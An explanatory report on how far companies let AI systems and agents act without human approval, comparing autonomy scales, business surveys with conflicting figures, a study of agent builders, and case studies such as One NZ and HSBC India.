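# How Much Autonomy Firms Give Their AI Systems, and Why It Differs

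## What it means for a firm to let an AI system decide

Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they leave to it. Some let the software only advise. Others let it pay claims, take down posts or change program code, and a person checks the result afterwards or not at all. An AI system's autonomy level is how far it may go on a task before a person must act, and one company may run different systems at different levels. The choice of level matters more with AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. A program that only scores an insurance claim for signs of fraud leaves the payment to someone else, whereas an agent with access to the payment system can pay the claim itself.

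When a customer tells an online shop that a 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked, the shop could use the same software to handle the complaint in four ways. The software might look up the order and tell a clerk that a refund seems due, leaving the clerk to decide and to pay. Or it might prepare the payment and wait for the clerk to press a button. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output or action before it takes effect. The button is an approval gate, a point the software cannot pass without a person's consent. A shop willing to take more risk could let the software pay at once while a supervisor watches the refunds go out and can step in, which puts a human on the loop. Under full automation, no person reviews the refund before or while the money moves, though someone may still read the monthly totals.

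Arrangements differ in who holds the decision right, the authority a firm grants to make or carry out a given kind of decision. A firm can let software carry out a decision without letting it make one, as when software issues a refund only after a person approves it. A firm can also divide the decision itself. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) describes arrangements in which people set the direction and AI fills in the details, and others in which people and AI each settle a different portion and the firm combines the results. In a shop, for example, software might decide whether a kettle qualifies for a refund while the clerk decides whether to add a voucher. According to the paper, firms already leave pricing, routing and inventory to AI, while people still typically decide on hiring and corporate strategy.

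### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart shows who may decide, but it is often a poor guide to whose judgment prevails. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over their board but often little real authority.

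Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike at the outset. Each can investigate, at a cost. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project that is best for the boss, worth *B*. An uninformed boss does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, but that proposal is worth only *αB* on average, where *α* (between 0 and 1) measures how well the two parties' interests match. The boss's expected payoff is therefore

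$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

with the last term standing for the cost of investigating. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. The boss could say no, and has no reason to.

In the refund example, the clerk is the boss and the software is the subordinate. A clerk who checks the photograph and the order history before approving a refund holds both kinds of authority. A clerk who approves everything unread has an *E* of zero and holds only the formal kind, because every refund matches the software's proposal. This is nominal review, meaning human review that exists on paper but seldom changes the outcome. In the model, an uninformed boss does best by rubber-stamping, so a clerk who does this isn't necessarily lazy.

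How much will the boss investigate? Up to the point where one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(E)$$

The benefit of checking a subordinate's proposals grows with the stakes and shrinks as the proposals get better. The more often an AI refund system is right, the less a clerk gains from checking it, so clerks review less carefully as the system improves and are more likely to miss the rare bad refund. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates also gives each less attention, and that a short deadline leads to a cursory look.

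The analogy has limits. Much of the 1997 paper is about initiative, because people put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to overrule them, and this is a main reason to delegate. Software does not search the order history less thoroughly because a clerk rejected its last proposal, so that reason mostly does not apply, and the remaining reason is largely to save the clerk's time. Matching interests still matters, because a system that its developers tuned to raise customer satisfaction scores will propose refunds that the shop would rather refuse.

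An approver who knows little can still have some control. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who cannot tell which project would be ruinous, but who can refuse to sign until the subordinate proves that the proposed project is not the ruinous one. Similarly, a clerk who approves refunds only after seeing the customer's own photograph of the damage has some real control, even without studying the file.

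The paper's closest match for the supervisor who watches refunds go out is "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate needs no prior approval and the boss can reverse a decision later at a cost. The boss therefore lets small mistakes stand. If reversing a refund costs the shop 15 dollars in staff time and goodwill, an attentive supervisor will notice a mistaken 10-dollar refund and leave it alone.

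This complicates measurement. The paper suggests counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect to be overruled. The equivalent for AI is the number of overrides, cases where a person replaces what the system decided or recommended. A low number may mean that nobody is reading the system's output, that the system is accurate, or that its developers trained it on the clerks' past rejections. In the last case, the clerks' judgment still determines the outcome without their having to intervene.

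### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale for ranking degrees of automation comes from a 1978 MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels, and at level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

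The recommended refund is at level 4 and the approved one is at level 5. "Acting under watch" covers two levels. The system is at level 6 if the payment waits ten minutes in a queue that the supervisor can stop. It is at level 7 if the supervisor learns of the payment only after it has gone out, and then has to try to recover the money. The scale is still used. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, relates its own five levels to ranges on it.

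A single number, however, doesn't show which parts of a task the software does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and rated each function separately. In the kettle case, the software does nearly all of the gathering and analysis under every arrangement. The four arrangements differ only in the last two functions.

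That split affects real authority. Two shops might both require a clerk's approval, but in one the clerk sees the customer's message and photograph, while in the other the clerk sees a two-line summary that the software wrote. Both shops are at level 5 on the older scale, but the second clerk can judge the software's proposal only by information that the software selected.

The newest of the main scales starts from the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and name five levels after the user's role:

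- Level 1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or faces a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

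An "approver", the user's role at level 4, approves only certain actions. A shop at this level might require approval only for refunds above 200 dollars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for ranking the risks of agents that firms build for themselves, adopts the five levels and likewise interprets level 4 as requiring approval in specified risk scenarios. A shop whose clerk must approve every refund is near the bottom of the scale, because a level 1 agent does not carry out its own suggestions until the user agrees. A supervisor who can reverse single refunds does not fit neatly into any level. An observer has less power than this supervisor, because the observer's off-switch can only stop everything at once.

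| How the shop handles refunds | Ten levels (1978) | Choosing and carrying out (2000) | User's role (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | 4 | Software suggests, clerk pays | 1 |
| AI acts after approval of every refund | 5 | Software suggests, software pays | 1 |
| AI needs approval only above 200 dollars | 5 above the limit, 7 or more below | Depends on the amount | 4 |
| AI acts under watch | 6 or 7 | Software does both, supervisor can intervene | Between 4 and 5 |
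| AI acts alone | 8 to 10 | Software does both | 5 |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A firm can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a simple one run unattended all day on a narrow job. This is the right starting point for comparing firms, since two of them can buy the same model and grant it different rights. However, the test they propose comes close to measuring capability again. An evaluator would run the agent without help, add human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark, and assign an autonomy level based on the help it needed. This shows the least supervision an agent can manage with, but a firm may well impose more.

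On Feng and colleagues' scale, the "user" can also be another AI system, so an agent whose approver is a second agent may count as level 4 even though no human is in the loop. The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reproduces another scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", a system that contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, at level 3, and the agent takes the lead.

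### What to count

If the shop's managers have settled on a scale for reporting how autonomous their AI is, they still have to choose a unit. They could report on the firm as a whole or on each use case, meaning one application of AI to one task. They could also count single decisions, such as the kettle refund, or software actions. The refund takes several actions: opening the order, fetching the photograph, checking the policy and submitting the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action as different things to govern.

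Whether we count use cases, decisions or software actions can change which firm ranks as giving its AI more autonomy. For example, two invented retailers each have ten use cases and 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a month. Retailer A lets its software settle small refunds alone, and these make up 95,000 of the decisions. A person approves each of the other 5,000, which come from nine use cases such as supplier contracts and trade credit. At Retailer B, clerks approve all 95,000 refunds, while the software makes the other 5,000 decisions alone, across nine back-office use cases. At both firms, a refund takes four software actions and any other decision takes sixty. When a person has to approve a decision, the approval covers only the final action.

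| Share that needs no human approval | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has at least one such use | Yes | Yes |
| Use cases | 10% | 90% |
| Decisions | 95% | 5% |
| Software actions | 99% | 86% |

Asking whether a company lets any AI act alone would not distinguish A from B. Counting use cases makes B look far more autonomous, while counting decisions makes A look far more autonomous. Counting actions makes both look almost unsupervised, because an agent takes many harmless steps for each one that a person has to approve. Published figures mix these units. The Bank of England, which has its own four-step scale, counts use cases, while a decision matrix from MIT sorts decisions.

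Even a count of decisions gives a 12-dollar refund the same weight as a supplier contract. If A's small refunds average 12 dollars and its other decisions average 2,000, the software alone decides 1.14 million dollars out of 11.14 million, or about 10%. The dollar amount is a rough proxy for error cost, the loss that a firm or its customers bear when a wrong decision takes effect. By that measure, A looks cautious again.

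All these figures describe formal authority. Suppose that Retailer B employs ten clerks to approve refunds, each for 140 hours a month, which gives them 53 seconds per refund. If it takes four minutes to study a file properly, they can study 21,000 of the 95,000, which makes *E* about 0.22. They approve the other 74,000 on the software's recommendation without properly studying them. Including the 5,000 decisions that need no approval, the software effectively makes 79% of the firm's decisions, compared with 5% in the table. The clerks may still control most of the money if they study the largest refunds and approve the small ones without checking. The approval records would not show whether they did this or picked about one file in five at random.

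## What surveys across industries report, and why their figures disagree

Since mid-2025, consultancies, software vendors and business publishers have asked thousands of managers how far their companies let AI act alone. The figures range from 6% to nearly 90%. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit, found that 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to run their core processes, according to the *Fortune* article *HBR* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of respondents to a survey for the software company SAS said agents play some decision-making role in their organisations.

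Other results fall in between. Quinn reports in *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI* that Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that 13% of organisations use fully autonomous agents. Pogorelec reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (November 2026) that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers say their teams' AI can act on its own. Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) attributes that survey to the technology consultancy Avanade.

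In December 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released a survey it ran with Oxford Economics, a research company. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives as the main result that 41% of respondents said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% reported full controls over most or all of their agents. EY (2026) had released a smaller US poll with a similar message in September.

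The table adds two surveys by the consultancy Deloitte, *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), and one that HFS Research ran with Genpact, a business services company. Press accounts mostly give the answers without the full questions, so the third column uses the reported wording.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result | Who paid or took part |
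|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | How far they trust agents | 6% fully, with core processes; 43% only with limited or routine tasks; 39% only in supervised or noncore uses | Workato (automation software) and Amazon Web Services |
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 3,235 directors and executives involved in AI, 24 countries | Plans to deploy agents within two years; maturity of agent governance | 74% plan to; 21% call it mature | Deloitte |
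| Dynatrace, 2026 report | More than 900 leaders responsible for agents | Whether their agents are autonomous, supervised or both | 13% fully autonomous; 64% a mix | Dynatrace |
| Deloitte, April–June 2026 | 501 US leaders at firms that at least pilot agents | Whether most agents will be "generally autonomous" within four years | 61% expect so | Deloitte |
| SAS, reported September 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers, 28 countries | Whether agents play some decision-making role; whether they trust agentic AI | Nearly 90%; 66% | SAS |
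| EY US poll, September 2026 | 202 AI decision-makers at listed companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Whether some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% of those using agents | EY |
| Avanade, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Whether AI can act within defined rules without routine review, or finish processes with no approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI | Avanade |
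| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Whether agents may make or approve material decisions; whether controls cover most or all agents | 41%; 6% | EY |
| HFS Research | 545 senior executives, 11 industries | How they operate agentic systems | Nearly 80% in assisted or supervised modes | HFS Research and Genpact |

### Permission, practice and trust

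One company's truthful answers could place it at both ends of this range. For example, Retailer A is the invented shop whose software settles small refunds alone while people approve everything else. Its managers would tell SAS that agents play a decision-making role, and tell Avanade that their AI can act within defined rules without routine review. But they would also tell HFS that people keep approval over key decisions, and would probably tell EY that agents make no material decisions. They would not be among the 6% in the Harvard survey.

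The two figures for trust, 6% and 66%, are less contradictory than they look. The Harvard survey's 6% includes only respondents who fully trust agents to handle core processes autonomously, while SAS's 66% includes anyone who said they trust agentic AI. A manager who lets an agent sort support tickets but keeps it away from payroll could be in the 66% but not the 6%. Many people in the Harvard survey were also rating something their company barely used. Lichtenberg reports that 9% had fully deployed agentic AI and that half were piloting it or exploring uses.

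Companies use AI agents even when their leaders have little trust in them. Every company in Deloitte's 2026 survey was at least piloting agents, yet 70% of the leaders said they don't feel they can trust and govern them.

Some figures mix what companies do with what they intend. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, reported that 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, so the share that had deployed any could be much smaller. VentureBeat's 56% covers companies that let agents change live software on automated checks alone and companies that plan to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Deloitte's 61% is entirely a forecast. Forecasts about AI in companies can be far off. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents reporting a smaller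 workforce was about half the share who had expected one a year earlier.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. McKinsey describes agentic systems as capable of acting autonomously across workflows, which is a statement about the product. When Avanade's respondents said what their AI "can" do, some may have meant what the software is able to do, and others what their company permits.

Avanade's wording is also loose enough to cover a fixed rule that files invoices by supplier, since such a rule acts "within defined rules without routine review". One of its five categories is robotic process automation, software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes, and nobody would expect a clerk to approve each click. Yet the figure for such scripts is 56%, the same as for predictive models and close to the 59% for chatbots and the 54% for standalone tools that write text or code. The figures for technologies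 this different should be further apart. Respondents may have been giving a general view of their company's AI instead of recalling how each system works.

Fewer respondents say yes when a question names a specific act. EY asked about "material" decisions without defining "material", and 41% said yes. EconoTimes reports that 21% said agents could initiate financial transactions and 19% said they could sign and execute contracts. The figures are compatible because a material decision might concern prices or staffing instead. Even "initiate" is ambiguous, because an agent can start a payment that a person must still release.

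The term "autonomous" is also ambiguous, since many managers evidently apply it to systems whose decisions a person must approve. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 90% of companies want to move toward autonomous IT operations and 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. At least 67% must have given both answers. In an earlier EY survey, US executives expected agents to manage business units, but 89% said that built-in human intervention would always be crucial.

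### Some agents or all agents

The other figures that Quinn reports from Dynatrace's survey suggest that many companies let agents run unsupervised, although the 13% figure suggests that few do. In the survey, 64% of companies deploy a mix of autonomous and human-supervised agents, and 87% build or deploy agents that need supervision. If the 13% and the 64% are separate groups, 23% of companies remain, and they and the 64% add up to exactly 87%. So the 13% are probably companies whose agents are *all* autonomous. On that reading, 77% have at least some autonomous agents, and a headline with that figure would have been as accurate as one with the 13%.

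EY's gap between 41% and 6% comes partly from the same switch of units. A company counts toward the 41% if it lets any agent make or approve material decisions, but it counts toward the 6% only if it has monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of its agents. A company that closely monitors the one agent that approves purchase orders, but not the nineteen that summarise meetings, would be in the first group and not the second, even though its only risky agent is under control. The 6% is also lower because it requires all three capabilities at once. According to EconoTimes, 52% of respondents had real-time oversight of most or all agents, and 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

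The remaining 35% did not say they could stop an agent immediately. This figure is more worrying than the 6% because it doesn't depend on how EY defines a complete set of controls.

The other surveys also count companies, so they don't measure how many decisions agents make or how much money is involved. The Bank of England's finance survey counts use cases, so its figures are not comparable with any of theirs.

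### Who answers

Executives and specialists describe the same companies differently. In the IT operations survey, the technical specialists who deploy and run the systems favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did. They also rated their organisation's data lower and had less confidence in its governance of AI. Because both groups answered the same survey, this is the best evidence here that survey results depend on who answers. It suggests that polls of senior leaders overstate how ready companies are to let AI act alone.

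Avanade surveyed managers about their own teams, so its figures, as Pogorelec notes, reflect what managers believe is running. Of these managers, 45% think their people use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 37% say AI has made it unclear who owns a decision. If the 45% are right, some of the AI that these companies describe as needing approval gets only nominal review.

Screening also affects the figures. Dynatrace polled only leaders responsible for agents, Deloitte's 2026 survey included only companies that had at least begun a pilot, and EY's US poll covered only large listed companies, so none of these percentages describes companies in general.

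### Whether any two surveys are comparable

If the 77% reading is right, Dynatrace's survey and EY's US poll are the closest pair. Both then measure the share of companies with at least some agents working without close human supervision, which is 77% in Dynatrace's survey and 85% in EY's. The eight-point gap is unsurprising because EY's companies are larger, "without real-time human involvement" is not quite the same as "autonomous", and about half of the projects in Dynatrace's survey were still pilots or proofs of concept. This agreement is weak evidence that most large companies using agents let at least one of them run without a person watching.

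Surveys of controls are harder to compare. In EY's survey, 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. In the Harvard survey, 12% felt that risk and governance controls were fully in place, and in Deloitte's 2025 survey, 21% claimed a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte says such governance includes real-time monitoring, audit trails, and clear boundaries between decisions that agents make alone and those that need approval. In the same Deloitte survey, 30% called their company highly prepared for AI in risk and governance. The shares are higher where the wording is looser, and the figures can't be used to infer a trend over time.

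### Who pays

Most of the sponsors sell something that a worried manager might buy. EY and Deloitte advise on risk. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring, or "observability", which its report calls a crucial layer at every stage of an agent's life. Workato sells automation software, and the Harvard report it co-sponsored presents "enterprise orchestration", which connects systems and data under central governance, as a way to prepare for agents.

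The effect of sponsorship on the autonomy figures is unknown, because no two sponsors in the table asked similar respondents the same question. Sponsorship predicts a survey's recommendation better than its percentage. Dynatrace and EY both gain if companies feel they need more oversight, yet Dynatrace reported 13% and EY 41%. A sponsor can use a low figure to argue that companies need monitoring before they dare to use autonomous agents, or a high one to argue that they need it urgently because many already use them.

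Of respondents who had the full set of controls that EY calls an "agentic chain of control", 64% named task-level time or cost savings as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the rest. EconoTimes points out that this association does not show that the controls caused the savings. The finding also deserves particular care because it bears directly on what EY sells.

The group with full controls is small, at about 105 people (6% of 1,754). In a random sample of that size, chance could shift the 64% by about nine points either way, so the 25-point gap is probably not due to chance. Some of EY's other comparisons are less certain. For example, 60% of the group put efficiency gains into new products, services or business models, against 50% of the others, and chance alone could nearly explain that difference.

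A bigger problem is that respondents named their leading benefits without reporting how much they saved. A company that saved very little could name time savings as its leading benefit if agents had not helped it in any other way, while one that saved millions might rank faster product development higher.

Even if savings were measured in dollars, their link with controls would have several possible explanations. A company that has used agents for years has had time to build controls and find profitable uses. Savings might pay for controls, since companies with full controls were more likely to put efficiency gains into technology or business transformation (65% against 53%). And a respondent who thinks well of the company's AI programme may rate both its controls and its benefits highly.

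Autonomy itself could explain some of the difference in savings. Of companies with full controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of other companies. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Skipping an approval saves staff time, so controls would indirectly cause savings if companies skip approvals because they have good monitoring, but not if bolder companies simply tend to both adopt more controls and give agents more autonomy. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need cost records from before and after the controls were introduced, ideally from a company that introduced them for some agents earlier than for others.

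EY's figures on errors relate more directly to the purpose of controls. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. But a company with poor detection may not know about the errors that got through, so the 62% could be too high. EY also found that 99% reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair, but this figure is not very informative because EY did not ask how serious these were.

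### What people who build agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), first released in December 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked engineers instead of executives. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 running a pilot with real users. They also ran a 47-question online survey and kept the 86 of 306 valid responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Each of the 86 responses covers one system, so the unit counted is much closer to a use case than to a company.

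Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for longer. In interviews, teams said they limited steps because long runs are harder to predict and control.

An agent can have substantial authority even if it runs for only a few steps. If each software action counts as a step, the kettle refund took four, so an agent could pay it without anyone's approval and still stop within five steps. An intervention may also be just the user's next message. The step counts show that these agents worked in short stretches, but not whether they needed a person's consent at the end of each one.

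The study's 74% is the share of respondents who use human checking to evaluate their agent, with experts, operators or end users judging whether its outputs are correct. This can happen during development as well as in daily use, so the figure is not the share of agents with a human in the loop. Only 31 people answered the question, which allowed several answers, and 23 of them chose human checking. Fifty-two per cent used a language model as a judge, and 42% used rule-based checks. The paper's abstract describes these teams as relying "primarily" on human evaluation, but a question that allows several answers cannot establish which method they rely on most.

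The interviews are more informative than the percentages because they show where the limits are. In 16 of the 20 cases, people set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself but cannot change the order or the goal, so an executive answering a survey could classify it as either autonomous or not.

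Other teams restricted what the software can touch. One agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes bug reports but has no permission to change anything. Another recommends fixes that engineers carry out. Several agents that can change code work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and their changes must pass automatic checks before they reach live systems. In two cases, a second model scores the agent's confidence in each answer. Answers with low scores go to an expert, and people check a random sample of the rest. No executive survey in the table distinguishes these arrangements, though a mistake would have very different consequences under each.

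Builders also gave different reasons for caution than the leaders Dynatrace surveyed. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of builders chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The leaders most often named security, privacy or compliance concerns as barriers. The questions differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits what the interviewed teams said about limiting their agents' autonomy mainly because the agents make mistakes that are hard to catch. Tests can quickly show whether code works, but an error in insurance paperwork may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays treatment.

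The sample has obvious weaknesses, since Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks, a Berkeley conference, an online course and an industry meetup, and most interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that sell or use AI, including Google, IBM and SAP, supported the research with gifts. The data end in November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Companies may have loosened step limits since. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Builders also cannot say much about whether the people who check an agent's work read it carefully.

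Teams in the study vary the limits on their agents with the setting. Many release an agent inside the company first, where errors do less damage and an expert is close by, and 52% of the surveyed systems mainly serve employees. Agents that deal with customers have tighter limits, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

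## Different levels within one company, and levels that changed

One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company, had more than fifty AI agents in use in early 2026, with very different decision rights. Some can upgrade a customer's phone plan, while others only advise the people who run the network. The company is the main example in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR). The researchers held 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law.

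They sort decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers. It is risky if a wrong answer would do serious financial, operational or reputational damage, which is often hard to reverse. Rating each as low or high gives four types of decision.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Advice | Example at One NZ | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate | Choosing which customers a campaign targets | Review the list before launch |
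| Consequential | Low | High | Manage | Upgrading a plan or opening a support ticket | Set limits, monitor, handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable | Campaign ideas and content | Pick and revise what the AI produces |
| Strategic | High | High | Lead | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Decide, with the AI's recommendation |

The briefing also divides each decision into framing (defining the problem and the limits), acting, and learning from the result. The four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated, from gathering information to carrying out an action, all fall under acting. A company can therefore let software do all the acting while people set the limits beforehand and change them afterwards.

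One NZ follows the matrix less neatly than the table suggests, giving its agents more autonomy in some high-risk work than in a low-risk task. For campaigns, a marketer describes the customers wanted and an agent turns the request into a database query, which cuts the time needed to build a list by 60%. The researchers recommend automating this low-risk task, but marketers still review the lists before a campaign starts. In customer service, which the matrix rates as high-risk, agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, without a person responding to each one.

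The difference seems to depend on how much a delay matters. One NZ concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it, whereas a marketing team can probably spare a few minutes to read a list. MIT CISR expects that teams may give the list-building agent more autonomy as they gain confidence in it. The 60% figure is a percentage of questions, so it doesn't show how many plan upgrades the agents carry out.

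One NZ's leaders also set a rule that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use it to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a human in the loop. No company can guarantee this, with or without AI, but the rule is still useful for placing approval gates because it specifies an error that staff can test for, unlike an instruction to "be careful with customers."

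The marketing examples reveal a weakness in the matrix. Campaign ideas count as low-risk because marketers can discard a bad one before customers see it. One NZ's teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour, which the researchers describe as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. But the work is still advertising, and it is riskier largely because nobody checks each advertisement. The matrix is supposed to set autonomy according to risk, but here the autonomy itself raises the risk. A manager who uses the matrix should therefore ask how much damage a wrong decision would do without the current reviewer.

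In One NZ's network, fifteen agents each analyse part of the data, other agents combine their findings, and a supervising agent recommends how to manage power use. People decide, because the choice trades reliability against cost, customer experience and infrastructure priorities. However, One NZ has gradually introduced more closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own readings without waiting for a person. People can keep the strategic decision while software takes over more of the smaller ones.

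### Staged rollouts and named owners

One NZ introduces agents to small groups of customers first and expands only after validating the results. This limits the damage from an early fault, but it catches common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose an agent misquotes a price once in 5,000 conversations. A trial of 500 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no error, yet a million conversations would produce about 200. A company whose rule is that no price may be wrong therefore needs to keep checking after the trial ends.

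Every agent at One NZ must have a named business owner before it goes live. The owner is accountable for the agent's results, monitors its performance and improves it. Summer Collins, the company's chief AI and data officer, compares new agents to "very enthusiastic interns" who need coaching. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader working in the AI and data team looked after it day to day.

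Naming an owner addresses the unclear ownership of decisions that some managers reported in Avanade's survey. But the owner does not review every decision, just as a chief financial officer will not read each reconciled entry.

IMA India, whose members are companies, interviewed senior leaders at ten organisations for a series on AI in Indian business. One of them, a global bank, has a more formal process for introducing AI. A new use case starts as a controlled trial, moves to a pilot and then enters production in phases. Each use case must pass tests of model risk, cyber resilience, process controls and accuracy. A governance committee monitors each stage and can send the use case back to an earlier one, and many trials never became pilots.

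### Where Indian companies draw the line

HSBC India sets the level of autonomy by type of technology. The bank is comfortable with full automation for established machine learning, such as fraud detection, money-laundering checks and recognising salary payments. It requires a human in the loop for all output from generative AI, which writes text and other content. IMA India attributes this to how serious the consequences could be, because generative AI can produce fluent, plausible answers that are wrong.

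That explanation is incomplete. HSBC India's policy requires a person to check an AI summary of an internal meeting, where clumsy wording may harm nobody, but not a fraud alert, which can hold up a customer's payment if it is false. A rule based on technology is easy to apply because staff can tell which kind of system they are using without estimating how much harm an error would do, but it will sometimes require review of low-stakes work.

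HT Media, a news publisher, varies AI autonomy by department. Puneet Jain, who runs its digital business, described four levels: complete human control, "AI in the loop" (a person decides and AI assists), "human in the loop" (AI acts, but a person reviews first), and full automation. The editorial staff use AI in the loop because the company's credibility depends on its editors' journalism. The technology staff use human in the loop for personalisation and advertising products, and some operational tasks are moving toward full automation.

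The level of autonomy can also vary within a single department. At a global technology company, software handles purchasing from order to payment, while people in the same finance function make all decisions about financial strategy and acquisitions.

A company may have less choice about how much autonomy it gives its AI than its managers would like. One logistics group, which handles about 37 million shipments a year, has more than 30 agents in North American surface transport, doing steps that once needed a person for every shipment. Its international freight forwarding business has access to the same AI but remains largely human-led. Surface transport runs on one proprietary system with decades of uniform data. In forwarding, rules and customs vary by region and sometimes by branch, so a pilot built for one region does not work in another. The group would like to extend its agents further,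 but the state of its records is the main obstacle.

### One phrase for different arrangements

IMA India found that companies use "human in the loop", "AI as assistant", "review required" and "sign-off needed" interchangeably, and mean different things by them. At some companies, "human in the loop" means a person reviews every output before anyone acts on it. At others, a person is nominally available to take over cases from the AI system, but the system rarely hands any over.

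In the kettle example, a shop whose clerk approves every refund could describe its process as "human in the loop", and so could a shop whose software pays refunds on its own and lists a phone number for complaints. The clerk can stop a bad refund, but whoever answers the phone may never hear of it. IMA India concludes that comparisons between companies are unreliable for this reason. The same problem affects several of the surveys in the previous section, which asked managers whether their AI was "supervised" without defining the term.

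Even within one company, a policy that requires a human in the loop may leave each department to decide what that means. According to IMA India, companies with the clearest governance tend to have the most precise vocabulary. That is an impression from ten organisations, and well-run companies may simply be better at both.

### What interviews can establish

These studies are good evidence that an arrangement exists and of how senior managers justify it, but they can't show how common it is. MIT CISR has nine companies and IMA India has ten, and neither chose them at random. IMA India interviewed its own members. The call for participants in MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise* asks for about three executives from each company and for companies that already use or are piloting agents, which excludes any that considered agents and decided against them.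 Member organisations fund MIT CISR, and its patrons include consultancies that sell AI services.

Most of the people interviewed are responsible for the systems. The account of One NZ comes from earlier research, an interview with Collins and material that the company approved. A service worker who handles the agents' mistakes might describe the arrangement differently. The One NZ figures don't include error rates, so readers can't tell how often the company has followed its rule on prices.

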